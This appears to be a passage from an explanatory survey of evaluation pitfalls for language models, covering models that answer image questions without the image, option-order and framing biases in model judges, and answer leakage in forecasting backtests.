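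The experiment had technical problems. GPT-5.5 returned nothing in 79% of the runs without images, and a limit on output length cut off long answers. The accuracies in the table cover only questions that a model answered both times.

Ahmed and colleagues also applied the B-Clean rule to these answers. At least one model was right without the image on 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, while five random guessers would be expected to reach 69.9%. Most of the shortfall comes from MMMU-Pro, where the models averaged only 10% even with images, probably because of the output limit. Without MMMU-Pro, the published counts give about 70% for the models and 68% for guessers. Either way, the rule can't distinguish clues from luck on multiple-choice questions. The open-ended questions, which have no options to guess from, are more informative. The models got 17.5% of those right without the image.

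### Why training allows it

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to how developers train these models. Training penalises a model according to how little probability it gave the correct answer. Let H(A | Q) be the average uncertainty about the answer A for somebody who knows only the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) the uncertainty that remains when they also have the image V. The best model that ignores images then has an average penalty higher than the best model overall by:

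I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

This quantity is the information that the image adds once the question is known. For yes/no questions that the image always settles, ignoring the image raises the loss by 1 bit per question if "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, but by only 0.47 bits if the wording makes "no" correct 90% of the time. When the text nearly determines the answer, a model that reads the image has almost the same training loss as one that doesn't.

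Training data also rarely pair a question with a blank or unrelated image, so training does not penalise models for answering anyway. The proof describes ideal models that match the training data perfectly, but real networks may behave differently.

To test the idea, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on different mixtures of examples. A "valid" example has the right image, and the correct response to any other image is to decline. The researchers then measured how often the model answered as if the image supported the question.

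| Additional training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Declined a valid image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid, with text questions nobody could answer | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| Valid, blank and both wrong kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

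More training on valid images made the problem worse, which fits the theory. But these examples also taught the model to reply in a few words, leaving little room to mention a problem with the image. Telling the original model to answer directly had a similar effect, doubling its overall mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%.

The model learned to decline questions about blank images, but this did not carry over to wrong images. This matters in a hospital, where somebody may attach another patient's X-ray. A check for empty files would not catch the mistake, because the X-ray is the expected kind of image. This was also the hardest case for the model, even after training on every kind of example.

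The full method adds a preliminary stage that trains the model to match questions with images. It lowered mirage rates for all ten models tested, from 45–88% to 3–18%. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the automatic judge's rate was 39.0% on a sample where human reviewers found 24.6%. The models also declined to answer more often when the image was valid. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for 3.5% to 25.0% of valid images across four training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

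### Comparing an answer with an absent-image run

Users can ask a commercial model the same question with and without the image, even though they can't retrain the model. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to label answers for its experiments.

A companion to the Mirage study builds the comparison into a diagnostic system. O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *MARCUS*, describe three models for electrocardiograms, heart ultrasound and heart MRI, with a coordinating program that sends questions to the right one. According to the system's documentation, AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), the program checks an answer in three steps:

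1. It rephrases the question three times and compares the answers.
2. It sends the question without the image and flags the answer if the model is similarly confident.
3. It combines the agreement between rephrasings with the difference between the runs with and without the image into a confidence score, and declines or adds a warning when the score is low.

AshleyLab reports a mirage rate of 0%, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think. A system could also reach 0% by declining every question, so the figure means little without the share of sound answers that the check rejects. The check is likely to reject some. If most patients have a normal heart rhythm, a model may answer "normal" without the recording and give the same answer after reading the recording correctly.

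Probabilities help here if the model supplies them. Ahmed and colleagues define an evidence advantage:

evidence advantage = log(probability of the answer with the image) − log(probability with a blank image)

An answer whose probability rises from 0.90 without the image to 0.99 with it has an advantage of 0.10, using natural logarithms, and one that rises from 0.25 to 0.99 has an advantage of 1.38. Both end at the same confidence, but the image contributed much more to the second. An advantage of zero means the image made no difference to the probability. A positive value is less conclusive, because the model might be responding to a hospital mark in the image rather than to the content the question is about.

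Replacing the image can reveal more than removing it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist) uses blank and shuffled images on four medical benchmarks, and counts cases where a model makes claims about what it sees but gives the same answer whichever image it is given. Zafar (2026) adds wrong images chosen by software for their similarity to the right one.

Asking a model to decline unsuitable images can make it decline many valid ones too. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, this instruction lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate to 7.0%, but the model then declined 38.0% of valid images. Making it first decide whether the image fitted the question lowered the rate to 0.8%, but it declined 71.4% of valid images. A separate program that measures how well image and question match did better, with a mirage rate of 6.0% and 25.8% of valid images declined.

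### Dividing an answer between image and text

Text can also determine the answer when the right image is present. Mercor (2026) gave several models a photograph of a rash and a description of a patient who had been hiking in a rural area. Every model diagnosed Lyme disease, and only one of 30 runs noted that the rash lacked the typical bull's-eye pattern. The correct answer, according to Mercor, was a skin infection from a bug bite. This is a single case, and it is debatable because Lyme rashes don't always have the pattern.

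Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, measure how much image and text each contribute to one answer. Their method searches for a similar image and a similar text that together change the model's answer. It then restores the original image, the original text or both, and records the log odds of the original answer each time:

- image contribution = score with only the image restored − score with neither
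- text contribution = score with only the text restored − score with neither
- interaction = score with both − score with neither − image contribution − text contribution

Suppose the score is −2 with neither the original image nor the original text, 2 with only the image restored, −1 with only the text restored and 4 with both restored. The image contributes 4, the text 1 and the interaction 1, which add up to the total rise of 6.

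In one example, a model diagnosed a collapsed lung although the written report ruled it out. The image accounted for 86.8% of the total. The method flagged the case because this division was unusual for that model. The image's share was not suspicious by itself, since an X-ray ought to matter in such a diagnosis. When the researchers removed a cue connected with a tube in the image, the diagnosis changed.

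Hasić and colleagues also trained classifiers on data with planted shortcuts, including a hospital marker on 6% of a set of chest X-rays. The method ranked cases that relied on the shortcut above the others almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.987 and 1.000 on two datasets. These shortcuts were rare, so relying on them looked unusual. If a mark appeared on half the films, as in the 1,000-film example, relying on it could look normal, and the method might flag nothing.

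## Choices that follow the order or wording of the options

The order of the options can push a model toward one answer even when the question is complete. Wording can do the same, for example when a question about a plan gives the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. Researchers measure these effects with a swap test, in which they change something that shouldn't matter and check whether the answer changes.

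### From a list of options to a probability

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, or token. A typical multiple-choice prompt labels the options A, B, C and D and ends with "Answer:". Software then compares the probabilities of the four letters and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. To get a confidence score, it can divide each letter's probability by the total for all four.

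The score therefore measures how likely the model is to write a letter, and anything that makes the letter more likely will raise it. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, express this as a product:

probability of a letter = (preference for the letter × support for its option) / total of these products for all letters

Here "preference" includes any tendency to choose a particular position in the list. In the earlier example, where the layout added 2 to option A's raw score, the preference for A over B was e^2 to 1, or about 7.4 to 1.

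### Measuring the preference with an empty question

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied such preferences in GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. In one task, the prompt contained a few film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative", followed by a review for the model to label. Reordering four examples could raise a small GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model tended to repeat labels that were frequent in the prompt or near its end. It also tended to choose common words. When sorting texts evenly divided among 14 topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

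To measure the preference, the researchers replaced the review with a content-free input, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 0.5, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 0.618. Their correction divides by this baseline:

corrected score of a label = probability with the real input / probability with the content-free input

If a real review gets 0.60 for "Positive", the corrected scores are 0.60 / 0.618, or 0.97, for "Positive" and 0.40 / 0.382, or 1.05, for "Negative". The answer changes to "Negative" because "Positive" was slightly less likely with the review than without one.

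The correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at classifying news by topic from 43.9% to 73.9% when the prompt contained no examples. It made almost no difference on film reviews with eight examples, where accuracy was already 95.6%. Zhao and colleagues compare the procedure to zeroing a scale. They call it calibration, but it doesn't make the model's confidence match its accuracy, so a corrected model can still be overconfident.

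Accuracy also depends on the choice of empty input. In another test on news topics, it ranged from 57.3% with "abc" to 66.5% with an average of three inputs, compared with 48.5% uncorrected. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task where "N/A" isn't neutral. When the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and both are "N/A", the match biases the model towards "entailment". Dividing by that baseline can add a bias.

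### Letters and places

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models by moving the correct answer to the same position in every question. On MMLU, LLaMA-30B scored 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 Turbo was biased toward C, scoring 74.2% when the correct answer was always C and 60.9% when it was always D.

A model that favours option A may be favouring the letter or the first position. To separate the two, the researchers measured how much the share of correct answers the model found varied between letters. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters so that B could label any position, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters. This suggests that the letters caused most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias, though in some other models much of the bias remained without them. Ovcharov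 found the opposite on the Ukrainian judicial exam, where position mattered more than the letter.

Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order didn't help. Zheng and colleagues instead took a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and asked each one with its options in several orders. They used the results to estimate the average preference, then divided it out of the answer probabilities for the remaining questions. This takes little extra compute, but it assumes the preference is similar across questions.

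### Position bias in current models

On questions with clear answers, the order of the options now has little effect on strong models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5's accuracy went from 98.8% to 98.7%, and the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed just as little.

Position matters more when the options are close. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked models to choose between two gambles in both orders. When one gamble was better on both risk and return, none of the 1,260 comparisons depended on position. Choices depended on position in 14% of comparisons when the gamble with the higher return was also riskier, and in 42% when the two were about equally attractive according to the model's measured preferences. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites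 a compatible result from Tamba's study of four commercial models, in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

Developers who use a language model to judge other models' answers often ask it to make close comparisons. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar skill with 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. One design in each pair came from a published machine learning paper, and the other was a copy with a deliberate flaw, which typically changed about 2% of the text. Models saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the sounder design each time.

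Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time when each order was counted separately, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. By these figures, it was right in just one order for about 46% of pairs, which means it chose the same position twice. This happened less than half as often with the newer Claude Opus 5, which was right in both orders for 77.9% of pairs. These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers had removed pairs that some models solved in both orders. Several models also stated lower confidence when the sound design came second, even on pairs they got right both times.

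The same model can favour the first position in one task and the second in another. *BayesJudge* (2026) showed judges pairs of summaries in both orders and counted the cases in which a judge chose the same position each time. GPT-4o-mini chose the second position in 273 of these cases and the first in 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The second study is small, but the difference suggests that a correction for the bias in one task may not work in another.

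The share of first-place choices can overstate or understate the effect of order. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges favoured the first position, but the humans also preferred the answer labelled A in 58% to 64% of untied judgements on most criteria. The judges' high share of first choices could therefore partly reflect better answers in that position, so the researchers also reversed the order. A model could also choose the first option half the time by following the first place on some questions and the second on others. In *PerSo* (2026), 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, which does not rule this out.

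Some answer changes are random variation. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested three commercial models by repeating MMLU questions with and without reordering the options. For two of the models, reordering changed the answer about as often as repeating the identical prompt did. A swap test therefore needs repeated runs in each order.

There is a useful benchmark for judges that ignore content. If a judge picks the first answer with probability q regardless of what it says, the two orders produce different winners with this probability:

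q² + (1 − q)²

If a judge picks winners by coin toss, swapping the order of the two answers changes its pick for about 50% of pairs, and stronger position-following raises that rate. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a Gemma model named different winners for 78.8% of pairs, which fits a judge that picks the first answer about 88% of the time. Llama and Qwen models did so for 47.3% and 42.1% of pairs, and these rates alone can't show whether the models had a mild position bias or were just inconsistent.

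Giving a model identical options is another version of the content-free test. *Maya a1* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model with shuffled options removed most order effects on realistic questions, but a preference for certain positions remained when the options were identical. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found that several judges called identical answers a tie in either order, but order affected their verdicts when only one answer displayed citations. Passing the test with identical options therefore doesn't rule out position bias on options that differ.

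### An answer that gets 0.90 in first place and 0.20 in second

Suppose a model compares answers X and Y. When X comes first, it gets 0.90. When X comes second, it gets 0.20, and Y gets 0.80. A user who ran only the first order would see what looks like strong evidence for X, but the mean is:

(0.90 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.55

The first reading was 0.40 above an even split, and only 0.05 of that remains. Most of it came from position.

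The product formula gives a similar result. The odds for X are 9 to 1 in first place and 1 to 4 in second. If first place multiplies the content odds by some factor and second place divides them by the same factor, the content odds are the square root of 9 × 0.25, which is 1.5. The position factor is 9 / 1.5, or 6. Content odds of 1.5 correspond to a probability of 0.60. This differs from 0.55 because the product formula averages log odds instead of probabilities, but both values are close to 0.5.

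The same position factor of 6 would hardly matter if the evidence were strong. In the gambles where one option was clearly better, the average content signal was 6.1 in log odds, or about 450 to 1. If the better option were in the less favoured position, its odds would fall to about 74 to 1, which is still a probability of 0.987.

Averaging the two readings corrects for position because X appears once in each position. But readings of 0.56 and 0.54 have the same average, 0.55, as readings of 0.90 and 0.20. Order hardly affected the first pair, while in the second the model mostly followed position, and averaging does not make its comparison of X and Y any more careful. If the choice matters, the user should treat the second result as undecided and look for other evidence, instead of picking X because 0.55 is above a half.

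*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) supports this advice. It tested four judges on pairs with a reference answer. When a judge gave the same verdict after the order was swapped, its verdict in the original order matched the reference 60% to 69% of the time. When the verdict changed, the original one matched 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance.

A model that changes its verdict when the order changes may still have made a judgement. Ebadian and colleagues took pairs that a model judged correctly in only one order, and had another model check its written reasons against a description of the planted flaw. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasons identified the flaw in 92.0% of these cases. The model had apparently found the problem in one order and missed or excused it in the other. Averaging the two runs would produce a near tie, so the reasons from both are worth reading. They aren't proof, though,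 because Mikhailov and colleagues found that model judges could give reasons that fitted their verdicts even when people disagreed with those verdicts.

### Changes that should reverse the answer

Swap tests work for wording as well as order, but the right response depends on what changed.

| Change | Right response |
|---|---|
| Reorder the options | Same option, under its new letter |
| Describe a 60% chance of success as a 40% chance of failure | Same advice |
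| Change "should" to "should not" in a statement | Opposite answer to the statement, same view of the action |
| Change a fact that decides the question | New answer that fits the new fact |

A model that always answered "disagree" would be consistent across all paraphrases of a question, so the problem would show up only when the question was changed in a way that should reverse the answer. A new date in a forecasting question counts as a change of fact, because it changes how long the event has to happen.

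Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, used negation as such a test. They gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, including one about a repairman who can't afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. Each model had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" and, separately, with "should not rob the store", 30 times each. If it agrees with the first statement at rate p0 and the second at rate p1, consistency requires:

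p0 + p1 = 1

Four small open-weight models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, mostly disagreed with both kinds of statement. They agreed with each kind about a quarter of the time, and the two rates added up to 0.46. The total was 0.92 for American commercial models and 1.16 for a group of Chinese models. But averages over 14 dilemmas can hide large inconsistencies. In the robbery case, the American models agreed with the "should" statement 40% of the time and disagreed with the "should not" statement 98% of the time.

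This doesn't mean that the models approved of robbery. "Should" and "should not" can both be false if an action is allowed but not required. The prompt also left unclear what "agree" referred to, so a model might have answered "disagree" to reject the robbery itself. The main measure counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the action. People who read a sample of the responses found that 39 of the 102 counted as support did not support the action, and 25 of those 39 opposed it.

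Estimated support for the actions, based on the human labels, was 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not". The sample is small, but it suggests the models' moral views changed much less than their agree-or-disagree answers. Software that records only the one-word answer would not capture this difference.

Two other wordings added a goal, as in "save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store". Across all four wordings, support by the main measure varied by 0.47 for Grok 4.1 without reasoning and by 0.20 with reasoning. The longer sentences change more than negation, so these figures measure sensitivity to wording in general.

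### Gains, losses and stating both

A 60% chance of success is also a 40% chance of not succeeding, so a model should give the same advice for either wording. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* with 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. They used four probabilities and three wordings for each scenario, making 2,880 prompts, and asked seven models for a recommendation of "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

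Switching from the gain wording to the loss wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. Only 0.63% went directly between "yes" and "no". The most common change was from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording, followed by "yes" to "uncertain". The recommendation changed in 63.3% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 33.4% for GPT-5 and 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B, the most stable model. The loss wording also raised the models' stated confidence by an average of 0.35 on a five-point scale, although the probabilities were the same.

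To check for random variation, the researchers tested three of the models on 32 of the scenarios, rewritten in a conversational style. Repeating the same prompt changed the recommendation in 7.1% of comparisons, while switching between gain and loss wording changed it in 34.3%, so most of the effect came from the wording.

The most effective remedy tested was to state both probabilities in the prompt, for example "a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of not succeeding". This cut the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as when a prompt was simply repeated. Telling the model to work out both probabilities itself cut the rate only to 22.8%. The scenarios were invented and most had no established right answer, so the test doesn't show that the advice got better. As with averaging over option order, the more consistent answers may still be wrong.

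### When wording carries information

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite decision scenarios without altering their facts, and report that decisions changed in 28.6% of cases on average. Rewrites that emphasised values favouring the option the model had not chosen changed 36% to 47% of decisions across three small models, compared with 18% to 22% for ordinary paraphrases. More vivid wording had no more effect than a paraphrase on average.

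In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". The researchers treat these as descriptions of the same facts, but "unsafe" suggests that somebody may get hurt, while "contested" suggests that reasonable people disagree. A person deciding whether to remove the post could reasonably treat that difference as new information and change their decision.

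Small differences in meaning also complicate tests of stereotypes. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) correctly gives "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A" as equivalent wordings. It also pairs "men are more rational than women" with "women are more emotional than men", but somebody could consistently accept one of those claims and reject the other. Its results on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, are easier to interpret because the scenarios leave out the information needed to choose between two people, so "unknown" is the right answer whether or not the question has a harmful tone. Across eight models, measured bias was about twice as large on questions with a harmful tone as on the others.

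Even when two wordings are exactly equivalent, the choice between them can be a hint. A surgeon who mentions the 40% failure rate instead of the 60% success rate may want the patient to hesitate, perhaps because of something in the patient's history. If so, stating that reason in the prompt is safer than relying on the model to infer it from the wording. The user can then give both rates without losing the surgeon's warning.

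## Language-model forecasts that follow the question's origin or date

A forecasting question can give away its answer through its date, or through the fact that somebody chose to ask it. This happens mostly in backtests, in which researchers ask a model to forecast past events. Asking about the future would be a better test, but the answers can take months or years to arrive. A backtest can be scored immediately, but the score is meaningful only if there is no leakage, which is any information the model has from after the forecast date.

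The usual measure is the Brier score, which compares the forecast probability with the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

### Questions with only one possible answer

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. The answer was known to be no by 2025, so the question could be used in a backtest that year. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a "yes" could not have been confirmed by then. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on questions with known answers can therefore rule out "yes" without knowing anything about her health.

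Some forecasting datasets include questions whose presence in the dataset implies the answer. A dataset by Halawi and colleagues consisted of questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024, and one asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Nobody could confirm a "no" until 2036, so the question's inclusion implies "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had this flaw, as did at least 10% of those in a dataset by Tao and colleagues.

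These percentages would not change an average score much. If a model scored 0.20 on ordinary questions and a perfect 0 on the 10% that reveal their answers, its overall score would be 0.18. Paleka and colleagues also acknowledge having no proof that the flaws they found inflated any published result. The remedy is to include only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

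### Questions written from the news

To get more questions, some researchers have a language model write them from news articles published after the tested model's training data ends. News mostly covers things that happened. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues asks whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. The answer is yes, but nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific in this way, though they call the judgement subjective.

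News-based datasets also leave out questions that people would have asked. In 2024, a forecaster might have wanted to predict a company's revenue for the third quarter of 2025. If the company closed in early 2025, journalists probably stopped writing about it, so the dataset is unlikely to contain the question, whose correct answer would be zero.

Paleka and colleagues ran a partial-input test to find out how well answers can be predicted from the questions alone. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer forecasting questions without any articles or other documents. Its pretraining data predated the events, and all its training questions came from an earlier period than its test questions.

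| Source of the questions | Chance | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, four options | 25% | up to 80% |
| The same method with a newer question-writing model and better prompts, four options | 25% | 55% |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | 50% | 55% |
| Manifold, a prediction market | 50% | 59% |

The paper's main text describes the first result differently, as over 80% on yes-or-no questions, but the table follows the appendix, which explains the experiment. The 50% baseline for Metaculus and Manifold is inferred from the paper's description of how the yes-or-no questions were balanced.

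A classifier could succeed without documents by learning something true about the world rather than an artifact. For example, it could learn that governments rarely fall within a week, which would help with real forecasts too. This might explain some of the small advantage on Metaculus and Manifold. It is less likely to explain the 80% on four-option questions, especially since rewriting the questions lowered that figure by 25 points. As with the hypothesis-only classifiers, the result shows that the clues exist, but not that larger models used them.

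### Searches limited by date

Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer. In a backtest, researchers set the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date, but this often fails. Websites update old articles without changing the publication date, and a page from 2019 may have today's headlines in its sidebar. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation, limiting results to pages dated January to September 2024. One result had a January date but mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

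El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return information from after the cutoff date. Google's filter let through at least one page with major later information for 71% of questions, and pages containing the answer for 41%. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. A language model had a Brier score of 0.10 when it forecast from the leaky pages and 0.24 when it forecast from clean ones (lower is better). Forecasting 50% on every question would score 0.25, so almost all of the model's apparent skill came from the leaked information.

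Even a page with the right date and no later additions can leak information, because today's search engine selected it. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned prominent results about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A model could infer from such results that something important would happen. It is hard to prove that later events caused any particular ranking, and Paleka and colleagues present such examples as strong suspicions.

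*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system with four safeguards: a date filter, a language model that checks the remaining pages for later information, date limits on other tools, and a block on websites that publish the answers. These should catch more leaks than a date filter alone, but they don't address the ranking problem. Deleting leaky pages can also make a question easier, because the page might have contained evidence for the wrong outcome before it was updated, which would have misled an honest forecaster. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching a dated archive instead, with a simple word-matching method or an older ranking model.

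### Outcomes stored in the model

A model can also have learned the outcome from its training data. Developers usually publish a cutoff date for that data, but it is only a rough guide. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with an October 2023 cutoff when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year. Its answer was that there was no public record of a meeting. When the prompt stated that the model's cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. The model may have guessed the day rather than recalled it, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

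Using only events from after the model's release avoids the problem but leaves few questions, and developers now release models sooner after the training cutoff. Economists who want decades of data often tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), such instructions fail because language models can't reliably judge when they could have known something. The paper's system checks the date of each claim separately and has the model rewrite its answer if a claim is too recent.

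### Identical statistics dated 2005 and 2030

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) developed a swap test to check whether a model follows an instruction to ignore later events. The test changes the date and keeps the evidence the same.

In one prompt, today's date is May 15, 2005, the US Federal Reserve's interest rate is 3.0%, annual economic growth is 3.6% and inflation is 3.5%. The model must forecast the interest rate a year later, using no knowledge from after May 15, 2002, except those statistics. A second prompt has the same statistics and the same 2002 cutoff, but today's date is February 15, 2030, and the forecast is for February 2031. A model that used only the statistics and its knowledge from before the cutoff should give similar forecasts for both prompts.

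The researchers repeated this with statistics from 80 quarterly dates between May 2005 and February 2025, each time setting the knowledge limit three years before the real date. They asked three open-weight models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, to forecast the interest rate, inflation and growth. Because language models vary their answers, each model made 100 forecasts with the real date and 100 with the 2030 date for every set of statistics.

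They compared the two sets of 100 forecasts using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. This is the largest difference, at any value, between the shares of forecasts in each set that are at or below that value. For example, if 80 of the real-date forecasts but only 30 of the 2030 forecasts are at or below 1%, the difference at 1% is 0.5.

A permutation test then estimates whether chance could explain the result:

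1. Pool all 200 forecasts and divide them at random into two groups of 100.
2. Calculate the largest difference between the random groups.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the random difference is at least as large as the real one.

That share is the p-value. With 80 dates, a few small p-values would occur by chance, so the researchers applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 80. The highest corrected value for any model and indicator was 0.008, the lowest that 10,000 shuffles can produce (0.0001 × 80). With a million shuffles of the November 2008 forecasts, that value fell to 0.00008. No model passed on any of the three indicators.

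### Forecasts from the financial crisis and the pandemic

A tiny p-value shows that the forecasts differ, but not by how much. The differences were largest around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Eliseev and Seleznev read samples of the responses for two dates with fairly similar statistics.

| | November 2008 | May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 1.0% | 0% |
| Economic growth | 0.8% | 0.4% |
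| Inflation | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| Forecasts with the real date, compared with 2030 | Lower for all three indicators | Higher for growth |

With the real date, the models mostly described the 2008 numbers as the start of a recession and the 2021 numbers as a recovery. Kimi-K2's explanations often mentioned events after the knowledge limit, such as stress in the financial system. DeepSeek-V3.1's didn't always do so. Its argument for a recession, based on the very low interest rate, seems reasonable by itself, but with the same rate and a 2030 date, it gave rising inflation as the greater danger. The date's effect can be seen only by comparing answers across dates.

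Individual forecasts are harder to interpret. For the 2005 prompt, Kimi-K2 correctly forecast an interest rate of 5.0% in May 2006. Its explanation was that the Federal Reserve would raise the rate by a quarter of a point at each of eight meetings. The model could have inferred this from earlier cycles of rate rises, or it could have memorized the answer and generated an explanation to fit.

The evidence from Qwen3 is clearer in a second version of the test, which sets the knowledge limit at the forecast date. Given statistics from August 2008, when inflation was 5.5%, the model forecast 2.1% for July 2009. One reason it gave was the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009, which had barely begun in August. Even with this leaked information, its forecast was far too high, as inflation in July 2009 was −2.1%.

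### Why a failed test need not mean leakage

Eliseev and Seleznev give several other reasons why the two sets of forecasts might differ. The model may misread the instruction and treat the forecast date as the knowledge limit, since prompts rarely set those dates three years apart. It may apply different parts of its permitted knowledge to different years. The year 2030 might have particular associations, for example from science fiction. The model might also ignore later events correctly when the date is 2005 but not when it is 2030, in which case only the real-date forecasts would be unaffected by those events.

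To test the effect of the date alone, the researchers set the knowledge limit at August 2025, close to the models' release, and varied only the future date, up to 2035. The models had no later events to remember, so their forecasts should have stayed the same, and they mostly did. But Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month, and forecasts from the February 2025 statistics changed about as much between future dates as between the real date and 2030. Most other differences were much smaller than those in the main test. Comparing Qwen3's forecasts only with the same month in 2030 also left a large gap. So sensitivity to dates may explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them.

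The models also failed the second version of the test, which removes the confusion about two different dates. However, this version allows another explanation, which is that a model may know a lot about the economy of early 2005 from reports written at the time, and nothing about early 2030. Using those reports is legitimate in a 2005 forecast, but a backtest would still overstate how well the model will forecast next year, when it has no such background knowledge.

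Passing the test would not have proved much either, because a model that used the same forbidden information for both dates could give matching forecasts. The results also come from only one strict prompt and three models that answer without extended reasoning, and Eliseev and Seleznev call them preliminary.

### Three models that are all certain and all right

Another possible sign of leakage is that several models are extremely confident about a past event and all are right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 Metaculus questions with answers from 2019 to 2025. Spiro counted a question as "likely leaked" if all three models gave the correct outcome a probability above 0.95. This rule flagged 154 questions (27.1%).

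| Brier score | All 568 questions | Without the flagged questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.183 | 0.242 |
| Claude | 0.161 | 0.212 |
| Gemini | 0.182 | 0.248 |
| Metaculus forecasters | 0.084 | 0.100 |

This rule would not separate easy questions from leaked ones. Suppose there were 159 questions on which any sensible forecaster would give one outcome a probability of 0.97. That outcome would occur in about 154 of them, and if all three models gave it 0.97, the rule would flag every one as leaked. Agreement between the models adds little evidence of a leak, because they tended to make the same mistakes (the average correlation between their errors was 0.77).

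The human forecasters' two scores work out to an average of about 0.04 on the flagged questions and 0.10 on the rest, so people found the flagged questions easier too. But a forecaster who gave the correct outcome 0.80 each time would score 0.04, while the models all gave it more than 0.95. The models did much worse than people overall, so it would be odd if they had better grounds for certainty here. This suggests that some of the answers had leaked, and that the flagged set is probably a mixture of easy questions and leaked ones. The arithmetic is approximate because the published figures don't quite fit the flagging rule. No flagged forecast should score above 0.0025, but the averages for GPT-4o and Claude work out to about 0.024.

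Removing the flagged questions doesn't give a clean measure of skill either. The rule removes only questions that the models got right, so their scores would get worse even if nothing had leaked. It also misses a leaked answer if one of the models gave it only 0.90. It would be more useful to also count the questions on which all three models gave extreme probabilities and were wrong. Calibrated forecasts of 0.97 should be wrong about 3 times in 100, so almost no misses would suggest that the models had remembered the answers.

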